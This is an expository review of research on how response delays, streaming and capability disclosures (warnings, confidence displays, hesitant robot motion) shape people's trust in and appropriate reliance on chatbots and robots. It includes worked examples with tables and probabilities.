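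An answer's speed can also help indicate whether it is right. If a chatbot that is right 80% of the time gives 70% of its wrong answers slowly but only 30% of its right ones, a slow answer has a 37% chance of being wrong and a fast one about 10%. A user who distrusted slow answers would then be better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Random pauses would make speed a less reliable signal, and in most experiments on delay the researchers set the timing themselves, so it was unrelated to the quality of the answer.

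### Visible work and silent waits

The best-known evidence that waiting can signal effort comes from *The Labor Illusion* (Buell and Norton, 2011), in which 266 people searched for a trip on a simulated travel website. Some got their results instantly. The others waited between 10 and 60 seconds and watched either a plain progress bar or a bar with a changing list of the sites the service was searching and the fares it had found. Everyone received the same itineraries and prices.

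Participants then answered four questions about the value of the service, such as whether they would want to use it and what they would pay. People who had seen the list rated the service 5.36 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.96 for those who had seen only the bar. Ratings tended to fall as the wait grew longer, with or without the list.

In a second experiment, 118 people searched on two rival sites, one instant and one slow, and chose between them. These are the shares who chose the slow site:

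| Wait | List of sites searched | Progress bar only |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 62% | 42% |
| 60 seconds | 63% | 23% |

The list clearly made people more willing to wait (p < 0.01). The conclusion that they prefer a visible wait to instant results is less certain. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had around 30 people, and a 62% share in a group that small could easily differ from half by chance.

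People often have almost nothing to look at while they wait for a chatbot to answer. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, studied this kind of wait with 240 regular users of AI assistants. Each completed three tasks with GPT-4o, either creative ones such as writing a slogan or advisory ones such as improving a reply to a friend who was considering a career change. The system delayed the first word of every reply by 2, 9 or 20 seconds, then displayed the text at the same steady pace for everyone. During the wait, people saw a pulsing cursor but none of the model's reasoning.

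| | 2 seconds | 9 seconds | 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughtfulness of the replies (1 to 7) | 5.76 | 6.09 | 6.11 |
| People who noticed a delay | 27% | 66% | 82% |

Replies seemed more thoughtful to people after 9 or 20 seconds than after 2, but no more thoughtful after 20 seconds than after 9. Usefulness ratings rose from 6.19 at 2 seconds to 6.44 at 9, and ratings at 20 seconds did not differ reliably from either. The delay did not detectably change trust ratings or the number of prompts people sent, even when they had to wait 20 seconds for each reply.

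Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Another 63 said it made little or no difference, and about one in seven suspected a technical problem, most often after the longest waits. A delay therefore seems able to signal effort to some people even without a display.

The effect was modest, about a third of a point on ratings that were already high. It may have been weakened because each person experienced only one length of delay and had no faster replies for comparison. People wrote their own prompts, so the replies also differed, but random assignment should have evened this out. The tasks had no right answers, so the experiment couldn't show whether the people who found the replies more thoughtful were better or worse at judging them.

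### When slowness counts against an algorithm

People may draw the opposite conclusion when the machine is making a forecast. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, report seven studies with 1,928 participants. (Maastricht University's *A system's response time and its psychological consequences*, a summary by Efendić, speaks of nine studies. The paper's supplement contains two more, but the count of 1,928 belongs to the seven.)

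In one study, 486 people imagined forecasting sales with help from either a colleague or an algorithm. They read that some predictions had come immediately and others after a long pause, and rated the likely accuracy of each on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Source of the prediction | Quick | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Human colleague | 3.34 | 4.85 |
| Algorithm | 4.91 | 4.69 |

Taking longer helped the colleague a great deal but hurt the algorithm slightly. Participants thought both put in more effort when they were slow. But roughly four in five considered sales forecasting difficult for a person, and about as many considered it easy for an algorithm. More apparent effort went with higher accuracy ratings for the colleague but not for the algorithm.

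Neither the effort account nor the incompetence account fully explains this result, because people took the delay as a sign of effort but gave the algorithm no credit for it. Efendić and colleagues can't say exactly why slow algorithms fared worse, though they suggest that people may suspect a bug. In another study, 200 people rated how likely they were to drop the algorithm's prediction and ask a colleague instead. They were more inclined to do so after a slow prediction (3.90 out of 7) than after a quick one (3.48). A separate group who knew nothing about the timing scored 3.54, so people seem to have penalized slowness more than they rewarded speed.

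The penalty for slow answers grew as people saw more of them. When 236 people rated an algorithm's predictions for 12 football matches, those given a fast algorithm rated the first prediction 4.77 out of 7 and the last one 4.74. With a slow algorithm, the ratings dropped from 4.33 to 3.96.

In the final study, 200 people saw 12 football predictions, each with a response time of either about 1 to 3 seconds or about 11 to 13 seconds. They picked three and earned five pence for each one that came true. Fast predictions made up 63.5% of the choices, although the researchers had assigned the times at random and the fast predictions were no more likely to be right. Americans, who knew less about the English league, chose them more often than British participants did (67.6% versus 59.3%).

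Participants in these studies read how long the algorithm had taken but did not wait through the delay themselves. The studies therefore test what people infer from slowness, not how they might use the extra time.

People judge algorithms more harshly for answering slowly in some settings, but not in all. *The Role of Response Time for Algorithm Aversion* (Lebedeva, Kornowicz and colleagues, 2023) reports a laboratory experiment in which 116 students could earn money by using an AI system's advice. Longer response times were associated with less reluctance to take the advice (algorithm aversion), both in tasks that called for quick intuition and in those that called for careful thought. One study in the supplement to Efendić and colleagues' paper also found that people judged slow predictions more accurate when the source, whether a person or an algorithm, had average expertise.

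### Streaming against instant display

Everyday chatbot use would be a better test than imagined sales forecasts, but response time usually varies with content. Long answers take longer to write, hard questions need long answers, and models that reason before they reply are often both slower and better. If users prefer slower answers, the reason may be the quality of those answers rather than the delay.

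*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) uses data from compar:IA, a French government website for comparing chatbots. A visitor enters a prompt, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor can vote for one or declare a tie. Normally the text streams, appearing on the screen as the model writes it.

In March 2026, the website began storing answers to save money. When a visitor entered a prompt that the same model had recently answered, the site chose at random whether to replay a stored answer or have the model write a new one. The developers added pauses to make replays look like streaming, but a bug made the pauses too short. A replay typically filled its side of the screen in 0.3 seconds, while a new answer to the same set of prompts typically took 4.3 seconds.

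Chance alone decided which visitors got a replay, so the effect of delivery can be separated from the effect of content. For a given model and prompt, the two groups should be alike on average, and so should the answers they saw. Chen and colleagues checked this and found, for example, that replayed answers were only 1.3% longer than new ones. Yet among votes that picked a winner, a replay lowered an answer's chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points.

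Another comparison used identical text from 265 stored answers that had received decisive votes (votes for one side or the other) in both forms. These answers won 57% of those votes when they streamed and 29% when they appeared at once. This comparison did not rely on the random draw, because every text had to be new before the site could replay it. But it rules out differences in wording as an explanation for the penalty, and the random draw rules out differences between visitors.

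Visitors could label their votes, and they described the instant answers as worse in substance. They were 21 points less likely to call an instant answer complete than a streamed answer to the same prompt, 13 points more likely to call it superficial and 8 points more likely to call it incorrect. The differences were similar when the text was identical. Visitors may have chosen the labels to justify a preference they already had. Even so, appearing faster doesn't make an answer less correct, so these votes are a poor guide to whether people can recognize a correct answer.

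Some of the penalty for replays came from contrast with the answer still appearing on the other side of the screen. Chen and colleagues could check this because visitors can also give a single answer a thumbs-up. When both answers were new, 5.6% of answers received one. The rate for replays was 3.0 percentage points lower beside a new answer and 1.4 points lower beside another replay.

People may mark down text that appears at once because it looks like a stock reply or as though no work went into it. Or perhaps they skim a block that arrives whole, and find text that unfolds at a readable pace easier to follow. The votes are consistent with either explanation. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment to test them, in which people would see the same answer over the same length of time, either unfolding at a readable pace or arriving mostly in a final burst. Half of them would be told that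 software sets the pace regardless of how much work the model did. Among those people, the benefit of streaming should shrink if it came from inferring effort, but remain if streaming just makes reading easier.

The result may not carry over to harder questions, because it covers only prompts that people repeated, such as asking for the capital of France. The ten most common prompts accounted for 62% of the answers. The comparison was also between an ordinary stream and a nearly instant display, so it doesn't show whether a slow stream is better than a faster one.

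### Slower streaming

For that question, Chen and colleagues used congestion. When a model's provider is busy, its answers slow down for everyone, whatever they asked. The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate how long each answer would usually take, given the model, the month, and the length of the answer and its reasoning. An answer's slowness is how far it exceeds this, on a logarithmic scale where 0.69 means twice as long as usual.
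2. Measure a model's congestion on a given day by the average slowness of its answers to other visitors.
3. Compare models on the same day to see how congestion affects the outcome, such as whether the visitor asks a second question.
4. Divide that effect by the effect of congestion on the slowness of the visitor's own answer.

One unit of congestion slowed the answers a visitor received by 0.94 units and lowered the chance of a second question by 1.8 percentage points. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a loss of about 1.9 points per unit of slowness (2.0 using unrounded figures). This method assumes that congestion affects visitors only through the wait, which may not be entirely true. A blocked server can slow the whole website, and answers on congested days contained slightly less reasoning.

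Across 324,029 conversations, slower streaming had no detectable benefit in the votes. The congestion estimate for doubling the time ranges from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 1.4, which is consistent with a moderate loss but not a large gain.

Using all the variation in wait times, not only the part due to congestion, Chen and colleagues found that each doubling of the wait reduced the share of visitors who asked a second question by 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23.1%. The share hardly fell across the fastest four-fifths of conversations, where visitors typically waited 10 to 40 seconds. In the slowest tenth, where they typically waited 111 seconds, it was 3.6 points lower than in the fastest tenth.

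The same study looked at 4.4 million replies in WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing their chats. Slower replies also made these users less likely to continue. But the replies were much quicker, typically taking 6 seconds, and most of the drop appeared as soon as a reply fell outside the fastest tenth. So the delay users will tolerate may differ between chatbots.

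A user who doesn't ask a follow-up question isn't always worse off, since they may have stopped because the first answer was enough. But when both answers were slow, the votes could not have reflected the wait, because a vote only compares one answer with the other.

### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict between these findings comes from differences in what people could see while they waited. Buell and Norton's customers valued a list of searches, and the French visitors preferred text that unfolded in front of them. In both cases, extra time added no value once people had something to watch. Chen and colleagues note that in a later experiment by Buell and Norton, showing the search affected the service's perceived value, but changing the number of sites it actually searched did not. People can value work they see on the screen without knowing whether it improved the result.

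Tan and colleagues found a benefit from delay with only a cursor on the screen, but they delayed the first word. Congestion instead lengthened the time to the last word, in answers that already took a median of 20 seconds. It may be that a reply seems less glib after 9 seconds than after 2, but that extending a 20-second wait to 40 only makes people wait longer. The thoughtfulness ratings leveled off after 9 seconds, which fits this explanation.

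The difficulty of the task matters as well. In two experiments with 100 people each, Efendić and colleagues described some predictions as very difficult, because only one or two pieces of information were available, and others as easy, because nine or ten were. Slow predictions seemed more accurate than fast ones when the task was difficult. When it was easy, they seemed less accurate in one experiment and no different in the other. These results combine human and algorithmic predictions, and timing had no significant effect for algorithms alone, so they are limited evidence about AI systems. But it would make sense for people to accept a delay from a chatbot giving career advice and to suspect a fault in a program that takes as long to do a sum.

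Expectations may also have changed since 2020. Chatbot companies now offer both "fast" and "thinking" modes, so people learn that a slower answer can be better. People who have learned this might judge a slow forecast more favorably than Efendić and colleagues' participants did, but nobody seems to have repeated those studies.

Finally, the studies make different recommendations because they measured different outcomes, and a delay can improve one outcome while worsening another. Tan and colleagues suggest that developers of writing assistants might slow their replies, because the fastest ones seemed less thoughtful and useful. Chen and colleagues advise against adding delay to make answers seem thoughtful, because waiting didn't gain the answers any votes and led to fewer follow-up questions.

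Neither outcome shows whether people relied on the right answers. In the summary for Maastricht University, Efendić suggests that managers could adjust an algorithm's response time so that employees trust its predictions more, since algorithms tend to be more accurate than people. This might improve decisions on average, like the effort signal with the better chatbot in the table above, but employees would accept more of the algorithm's mistakes too. (Whether an artificial delay also deceives them is a separate question.)

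### Using the wait to think

None of the experiments on speed described so far reports whether a delay changed how often people accepted right and wrong advice. In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) tested whether waiting helps people tell good advice from bad. They had in mind consequential decisions, such as whether to consider someone for parole, where a better judgment would be worth a few extra seconds.

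The experiments, some online and some in person, used simple visual recognition tasks. Participants made judgments with advice from an algorithm, which came faster for some groups than for others. Park (2020), in *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*, a master's thesis on this work, reports that people followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less when the answers came slowly. In interviews, participants said they had often used the wait to reflect on and compare how they and the algorithm made their estimates.

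With a delay, people followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less, which is what we would expect if they were using the time to think. If they had taken the delay only as a sign of effort, they should have followed both kinds more, and if only as a sign of incompetence, they should have followed both less. The drop for bad algorithms, which would protect people from errors, was the weaker of the two effects.

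Telling a good algorithm from a bad one is also easier than telling one algorithm's right answers from its wrong ones. A person could learn that an algorithm is usually right, follow it more, and accept its occasional mistakes too. People doing a visual task can also use the wait to work on their own estimate, while someone waiting for a football forecast may have nothing new to consider.

In Tan and colleagues' experiment, only 5 of the 140 people who noticed a delay described using the time productively, for example to reread the instructions or plan the next question. All five had waited 9 seconds per reply rather than 20.

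*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared several ways of presenting a language model's advice. People spent much longer on advice that left them to work out the answer themselves than on advice with a plain disclaimer, but spending more time did not necessarily mean they relied on the advice more appropriately.

A pause may work better after people have seen the advice. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), laypeople answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants gave their own answer, saw advice from a simulated AI system, made a final decision, learned the right answer and rated their trust in the system from 0 to 10. Trust was strongly related to errors. Doctors accepted 26% of the system's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses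 when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

Srinivasan and Thomason then added two kinds of ten-second pause. When a participant's trust was low, the system showed a message that the AI was thinking, then gave its advice. When trust was high, it gave the advice and made the participant wait before deciding. Slowing people down reduced their acceptance of wrong advice but did not stop them from rejecting correct advice.

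The failure of the "thinking" message counts against the effort account, under which people should have taken the advice more seriously. It is weaker evidence about whether time to think helps, because participants had already worked out their own answer and had no advice yet to compare it with. Those who waited after the advice could look for why the two answers differed. The two pauses also came at different levels of trust, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference in results was due to timing. A fairer test would give both pauses to people with the same level of trust and count how much right and wrong advice they accepted after each.

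## Telling people what a robot can and cannot do

Extra time helps a cook only if they know what to look for. They can learn this through capability disclosure, which means telling or showing people what a machine can do, cannot do or is unsure of. Disclosure takes four main forms.

| Disclosure | Example | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| General statement before use | "I have trouble with wet eggs." | Discrimination, if it names a condition the cook can recognize. "I sometimes make mistakes" can only shift overall trust. |
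| Reliability figure | "I deliver 90% of eggs safely." | Overall trust only, unless the figure changes with conditions. |
| Warning about the present action | "This one may slip." | Discrimination, if warnings come mostly before failures. |
| Demonstration of a limit | The robot tries to lift a wet egg from the carton, and its grip slides off. | Discrimination, if the cook understands why the grip slid. |

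Suppose the robot has to carry 100 eggs, 80 dry and 20 wet, and would drop 4 of the dry ones and 6 of the wet ones. The cook has time to carry 20 of the eggs instead. If the cook knows only that the robot is 90% reliable, they have to choose 20 at random and prevent 2 drops on average. If they know that the robot drops wet eggs more often, they can carry the 20 wet ones and prevent 6 drops. If the robot can sense its grip and warns the cook before 8 of the 10 drops and 12 of the safe deliveries, the cook can carry those 20 eggs and prevent 8 drops.

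A single reliability figure is still useful for deciding whether to use the robot at all. A cook can use it to check whether the robot drops eggs less often than they do, and let the robot carry them if so. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, a review, reports that people are more sensitive to moderate or large differences in reliability than to small ones. A stated figure may therefore help most when the difference is small and people would be slow to notice it.

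### Expectations before first use

People form expectations of a robot before it tells them anything. According to *Warning*, a study of robot design, people with little experience of robots judge them by their looks and may assume that a human-shaped robot can hold a conversation.

*Taxonomy of Trust-Relevant Failures and Mitigation Strategies* (Tolmeijer, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "expectation failure" for cases where a robot works as designed but the user expected something else. For example, a robot might leave during an interaction to charge its battery. The paper scores each kind of failure by multiplying its likelihood by its impact on trust, each rated from 1 to 4. Unexpected actions scored 8, close to software faults (9) and well above hardware faults (3). These are rough estimates, but they suggest that a robot can lose a lot of trust without malfunctioning.

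One remedy is to lower expectations in advance. Paepcke and Takayama (2010), in *Judging a bot by its cover*, tested this by setting high or low expectations of personal robots. UC Santa Cruz's *robotic etiquette* describes a later experiment by Laurel Riek as supporting Takayama's findings. Riek had people hang a large banner with a mobile robot that was programmed to make mistakes, such as dropping its end. Those who had heard that the robot might malfunction recovered more quickly from its errors. They still didn't know when the robot would drop the banner, so the warning could have helped by making them watch more closely or just by making the drop less surprising.

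Low expectations may also affect how people respond to an explanation. *Expectations, Explanations, and Embodiment* (Yadollahi, Doğan and colleagues, 2025) reports two online studies with 600 people in total. The robots were Pepper, which moves around but has a fixed face, and Furhat, which stays in one place but has an expressive projected face. The first study checked that two-minute videos could raise or lower expectations. The videos meant to lower expectations showed the robots misunderstanding customers in a restaurant, behaving rudely and shutting down in the middle of a task. In the second study, participants watched one of these videos and then saw the robot fail at something new, with or without an explanation.

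Explanations improved people's view of Furhat, especially when they had expected little of it, but hardly changed their view of Pepper. With Furhat, people were more satisfied with the explanation and found the robot more expressive. Yadollahi and colleagues conclude that explaining errors can help repair trust, but neither of these outcomes shows that people relied on the robot more wisely. The low expectations also came from watching staged failures, which is closer to a demonstration than to a statement such as "I may make mistakes".

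### Showing a limit through motion

Robots often fail before anyone can tell what they were trying to do. If a robot arm grips a heavy cup and stops, an onlooker can't tell whether the cup is too heavy or the software has crashed. Hesitant motion can show that something is holding a robot back. In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) wanted motion that also shows what the robot is trying to do and why it can't.

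Their robot keeps its hand where it got stuck and moves the rest of its body as the hand would have moved. With the heavy cup, it raises its elbow. To find such a movement, the robot minimizes

c + (1/λ) Σ ‖ξₜ₊₁ − ξₜ‖²

without moving its hand or hitting anything. Here ξₜ is the position of all its joints at time t, so the sum penalizes sudden movements, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The cost c rewards body parts for imitating the hand's missing movement:

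c = −Σ ‖v_b‖ ‖w‖ (cos θ_b)ᵏ

The vector w is the movement the hand couldn't make, v_b is the movement of body part b (the elbow, shoulder or base), and θ_b is the angle between them. A higher k puts more weight on moving in the right direction and less on moving far.

For example, the robot could raise its elbow 10 cm straight up or move it 15 cm at 45 degrees to the vertical. With k = 1, the diagonal movement scores higher, because 15 × cos 45° is 10.6 and the vertical movement scores 10. With k = 3, the value used in the experiments, the diagonal movement scores only 5.3, so the robot lifts its elbow straight up.

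Kwon and colleagues showed 120 people videos of a robot failing at one of five tasks, such as lifting a cup or turning a locked door handle. Half saw the new motion, and half saw the robot repeat the failed action three times. With the new motion, 95% identified the robot's goal, compared with 60% without it. Participants also ranked five possible causes of the failure, and the correct one had an average rank of 1.98 with the new motion and 3.02 without it. The new motion made the goal much clearer when the robot was pushing a shelf, but it helped less with the cup because reaching for it already made the goal fairly obvious.

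People also rated the robot with the new motion as more trustworthy and were more willing to help it and work with it again, although both robots failed at the same tasks. The willingness to help makes sense, since helping is easier when you know what the robot is trying to do. Kwon and colleagues hoped that people would also be better at judging which other tasks the robot could do, but they didn't test this.

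The method doesn't show whether a task is impossible or the robot is too weak to do it. Someone who sees the robot straining at a door handle can't tell whether to fetch a key or turn the handle themselves. The method also works only when the robot's hand can't move to where it should go, so it can't show that a robot has failed to grasp something or doesn't recognize what it sees.

### Warnings before poor performance

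A robot can warn people before it performs badly, rather than demonstrate the problem once it is already stuck. *Warning Signals for Poor Performance Improve Human-Robot Interaction* (van den Brule et al., 2016) reports two experiments in which some participants could learn that a robot's gestures predicted poor performance, while for others the gestures predicted nothing. People rated the robot with predictive gestures as more trustworthy, understandable and reliable. Those who had learned what the gestures meant also took preventive action immediately after seeing one, which limited the harm done by the robot's mistakes.

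This is good evidence that warnings can make people better at telling when a robot needs help, because people helped when the robot was likely to need it. But they first had to learn the connection between the gesture and failure, which takes repeated experience with the same robot and isn't necessary with a spoken warning such as "this one may slip".

Jelínek and Fischer (2023), in *Trust regulation in Social Robotics*, compared disclosure of limits with four other strategies. Participants played a guessing game with a humanoid robot 32 cm tall, controlled by a hidden operator. The robot described or mimed a word for them to guess, and they could win a chocolate or lose it. Everyone went through five stages in the same order, and rated their trust after each:

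1. Proficiency: the robot set out the rules and presented itself as able to do the task.
2. Situation awareness: it referred to objects in the room.
3. Transparency: it described its limits and how it processed information, to prepare the person for a possible error.
4. Violation: it was mean or played against its partner.
5. Repair: it admitted its faults, showed remorse and then behaved well.

Trust differed significantly across the stages (p < 0.001). It fell after the violation (p = 0.005) and rose after the repair (p = 0.01). The violation mainly reduced moral trust, while trust in the robot's performance did not fall significantly (p = 0.07). People also found the robot more benevolent after it referred to their shared surroundings.

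Jelínek and Fischer report no separate test of the transparency stage, so we can learn little from their experiment about disclosing limits. Such a test would have been hard to interpret anyway, because the stages came in a fixed order and any change might have come from the earlier stages or from participants getting used to the robot. The repair stage has a similar problem, because the robot both apologized and started behaving well again.

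The analysis was also small, because Jelínek and Fischer excluded ten of the 24 participants after the robot had technical problems during their sessions. That is reasonable in a study of planned strategies, but those ten people had seen the robot's real limits. It would have been interesting to know whether they found its warning about possible errors helpful.

### Cues for people who rely too much or too little

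People may learn to ignore a robot that warns them constantly, so it could instead warn them only when they seem to be relying on it too much or too little. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) presents a way to detect this from people's choices, without asking them how much they trust the machine.

The method compares the machine's chance of success, P_auto, with the person's own chance, P_man. Someone who chooses the machine presumably believes it is better at the task than they are. If P_man is higher, the method classifies that choice as overtrust. If the person chooses to work manually when P_auto is higher, it classifies the choice as undertrust. To avoid reacting to a single choice, the system gives a cue only if the person has made the same kind of mistake at least once in the previous two tasks.

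In an online experiment, participants used a simulated drone to look for potholes in a road. At each checkpoint, they could accept the drone's automatic inspection or examine a photo themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather. After six checkpoints, a thunderstorm began and its accuracy dropped to 50%, while people examining photos themselves were right 86% of the time. An on-screen indicator always showed the drone's current reliability.

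Some participants had only the indicator. The others also got a cue when they relied on the drone too much: a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or the message "This choice might not be a good idea."

| Cue | Manual inspections, good weather | Manual inspections, bad weather | Correct results, bad weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
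| Tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Cartoon drone | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| Message | 17% | 63% | 72% |

People with only the indicator did not significantly change how often they inspected manually when the storm came. All four cues led to more manual inspections, and the message had the largest effect. Okamura and Yamada suggest that the message worked best because it mentioned the choice, while the other cues were just alerts.

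The message group was also significantly better than the group without cues at telling damaged roads from sound ones (p = 0.04). The differences in accuracy among the five groups were not significant (p = 0.18), but the message group's improvement is about what we would expect from the extra manual work. If people inspect 63% of the photos with 86% accuracy and leave the rest to the drone at 50%, overall accuracy should be 73%. The same calculation gives 58% for the group without cues. So the cue helped people recognize when the drone had become unreliable, but there is no sign that it helped them tell which of its individual results were wrong.

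The results come from 116 of the 194 people who took part. The other 78 flew the drone off course and ran out of time, so the sample may favor people who were comfortable with the controls. The cues also appeared only when the drone was no better than a coin toss, so they were never misleading. We can't tell whether people reconsidered the drone's ability or just obeyed the cues.

In a second experiment, *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) used the same message for undertrust as well. Seventy people inspected eight checkpoints in each of three periods of alternating weather. Among those who started in a storm, the share of manual inspections fell when the sky cleared, from 45% to 22% in the group that could receive the message and from 46% to 32% in the group that couldn't. Only the first drop was significant, but the groups had 14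 and 21 people, and the paper doesn't report a direct test of the difference between the groups.

In this experiment, the indicator worked better once people had some experience. When the storm returned, the group that had started in a storm and received no messages raised its share of manual inspections from 32% to 63%. Perhaps people can learn to use a reliability figure after seeing conditions change once, and a cue mainly helps them respond correctly the first time.

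### Confidence that tracks errors

Okamura and Yamada could give accurate cues because they controlled the weather and the drone's accuracy. A machine in ordinary use has to estimate its own reliability. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the quality of that estimate matters.

Sixteen engineers and scientists worked with an image classifier, a program that labels pictures of things such as cats and trucks. In each session, it labeled 50 pictures and was right about 80% of them. For each picture, participants saw whether the classifier had flagged it for help, and had five seconds to decide whether to take over. They saw the classifier's label and confidence only afterwards, and then rated their trust.

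Everyone worked with two versions. One used the probability that the classifier gave to its chosen label as its confidence, and this was often high even when the label was wrong. The other used a second neural network trained to predict whether the label was correct. These are the averages from the first eight participants:

| Per 50 pictures | Label probability | Trained self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
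| Needless takeovers | 9.37 | 4.1 |
| Errors let through | 4.75 | 2.37 |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |

With 40 right labels and 10 wrong ones, people using the label-probability version accepted about 77% of the right labels and 48% of the wrong ones. With trained self-assessment, people accepted 90% of the right labels and 24% of the wrong ones. They were clearly better at telling right labels from wrong ones, and this can't have come from checking the classifier's answer, because they hadn't seen it yet.

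People trusted the version with trained self-assessment about 34% more, though its labels were no more accurate. In a second round with eight more people and a different method of deciding when to ask for help, the difference was 52%. The reconnaissance robot's confidence statements had a similar effect on trust.

Warmsley and colleagues cite an earlier study by Ingram and colleagues in which showing a classifier's confidence did not increase trust, and suspect this was because the study displayed label probabilities. Their own results support that explanation, but the two versions they compared differed in both requests for help and confidence displays, so we can't tell how much the displays contributed. All their participants had experience with AI and worked at the laboratory that ran the study. People who know less about AI might respond differently to the same requests.

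### Doubt shown to bystanders

A robot in a public place may have to disclose its limits to people who have never seen it before. The campus robot that stopped at a puddle did this with a message behind a pair of lenses. Most of the people who helped just told it to go ahead, while four tried to clear the path and two pushed it.

Interviews by Yu and colleagues suggest that some people liked the robot's doubt for reasons that had little to do with its reliability. Nine participants said they enjoyed being needed or felt important or powerful. Four took the robot's need for help as a sign that robots were not about to take over. These feelings may make people more comfortable around a robot, but they don't help people predict how it will handle an obstacle such as a puddle. One participant disliked the robot expressing doubt at all and thought a robot should be "very binary".

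Yu and colleagues also warn that asking passersby for help could amount to expecting free labor, and that passersby may give unreliable advice. A company that relies on them to save money on remote supervisors shifts some of the work, and perhaps some of the risk, to people who never agreed to it.

What a robot does after admitting doubt may matter as much as the admission. In *Thumbs up or Pointing?* (Lingam, Woziwodzki and colleagues, 2025), 12 people wore augmented reality headsets outdoors and received a parcel from a virtual drone. The drone hovered seven meters away and signaled with lights and sounds that it was unsure where to land. It then either left, asked for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on the spot it had chosen, or asked the person to point to a safe place.

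People trusted the drone least when it left (p < 0.001 against both alternatives). They saw this as a failed delivery, even though leaving may be the right decision when a drone can't find a safe place to land. The thumb gesture scored highest on average for trust and ease of use. Some people found pointing uncomfortable, and one felt "more responsible" if the drone failed.

All three versions of the drone expressed the same doubt, so the experiment doesn't show whether doing so raised or lowered trust. It does suggest that people want to know what will happen next. The versions did not differ significantly in how safe people felt, perhaps because a virtual drone can't hurt anyone.

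### Whether disclosure discourages use

Companies might worry that admitting a good robot's limits will put people off using it, and this worry is reasonable when the disclaimer is vague. Suppose a robot succeeds at 95% of its tasks, and a cook working with it succeeds at 85% of the same tasks. If the warning "I may make mistakes" leads the cook to take over 40 of every 100 tasks at random, the pair will succeed at 91 on average, four fewer than the robot would alone.

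Warnings about particular tasks can instead help the pair do better than either would alone. If the robot warns the cook before 4 of its 5 failures and 6 of its successes, the cook takes over those 10 tasks and succeeds at 8.5 of them on average. The robot succeeds at 89 of the other 90, for a total of 97.5 successes, even though the cook took over some tasks needlessly.

Experiments partly support this reply. In the reconnaissance game, explanations did not significantly change how often people followed a robot that was always right. Okamura and Yamada's message seems to have led people to rely on a capable drone again after a storm. Warmsley and colleagues found fewer needless takeovers when the classifier assessed itself better. However, they compared good disclosure only with poor disclosure, so people might have used a silent classifier more.

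The objection also assumes that more use is better. If a robot is worse than the cook at handling wet eggs, the cook should use it less for that task. A company that hides this weakness to keep people using the robot exposes them to avoidable failures.

### When a robot misjudges itself

A more serious objection is that disclosure passes on the robot's mistakes about its own abilities. Suppose a robot says it is 90% sure of succeeding at each task, but succeeds only 70% of the time. If a cook who succeeds 80% of the time believes the robot, they will hand over every task. In 100 tasks they will expect 90 successes and get 70, 10 fewer than if they had done everything themselves. Without the robot's claim, they might have been more cautious.

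The cook could discover the problem by counting failures, but this takes time. In ten tasks, the robot would fail about three times on average instead of once. A robot that really was right 90% of the time would still have about a 7% chance of failing at least three, so the cook couldn't be sure. Six failures in 20 tasks would be much stronger evidence, since such a robot would have only about a 1% chance of doing that badly.

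People or designers could correct for a robot's overconfidence. If the robot is right 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, it could report 70% instead. The cook would then know not to hand over the work, but the corrected figure would be the same for every task, so the cook couldn't use it to tell which ones the robot could handle.

Suppose another robot is just as overconfident on average, but its confidence varies from task to task. On half its tasks it reports 95% confidence and is right 85% of the time, and on the other half it reports 85% and is right 55% of the time. Its average confidence is still 90% and its average accuracy still 70%. But a cook who knows this record can give the robot the tasks where it reports 95% and do the others. Together they succeed 82.5% of the time, compared with 80% for the cook alone. An exaggerated confidence figure can therefore be useful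 if it is reliably lower when the robot is more likely to fail.

Correcting a model's overall level of confidence is easier than identifying which cases are risky. Warmsley and colleagues note that temperature scaling, a common method that adjusts all of a model's probabilities with one learned setting, isn't designed to assess confidence in individual inputs. Their second network was meant to do that. Its advantage over label probabilities shows that poor self-assessment misleads people and that training can reduce the problem.

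Warmsley and colleagues acknowledge that no known method, including training, guarantees accurate self-assessment, especially in unfamiliar situations. Adaptive cues depend on that self-assessment, so a drone that overrates itself in fog would discourage people from inspecting the road when they most need to. A record of past performance can expose overconfidence in familiar conditions, but if a robot has carried only dry eggs, its record is a poor guide to how well it will carry a wet one.

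## What pauses and explanations cost

A robot that handles wet eggs badly could warn the cook, explain the problem or wait for permission. Each of these has a drawback, even when the robot would have delivered the egg safely anyway.

| Cost | Example | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | The robot holds each egg for four seconds before it moves. | The cook and anyone waiting for dinner |
| Reading and checking | The cook reads a message about grip pressure and inspects the gripper. | The cook |
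| Interrupted attention | The cook looks up from a sauce, and it burns. | The cook and the guests |
| Needless interventions | The cook takes over an egg that the robot was holding firmly. | The cook |
| Lost use of a capable robot | The cook gets tired of the warnings and carries everything by hand. | The cook and whoever paid for the robot |

The people slowed down by pauses and explanations aren't always the ones who benefit from them. A manufacturer may protect itself from complaints by adding warnings that its customers then spend time reading. Skipping a check can also save one person time at the risk of harming others. An engineer who doesn't review an AI system's change to a company's database saves a minute, but customers may lose their records.

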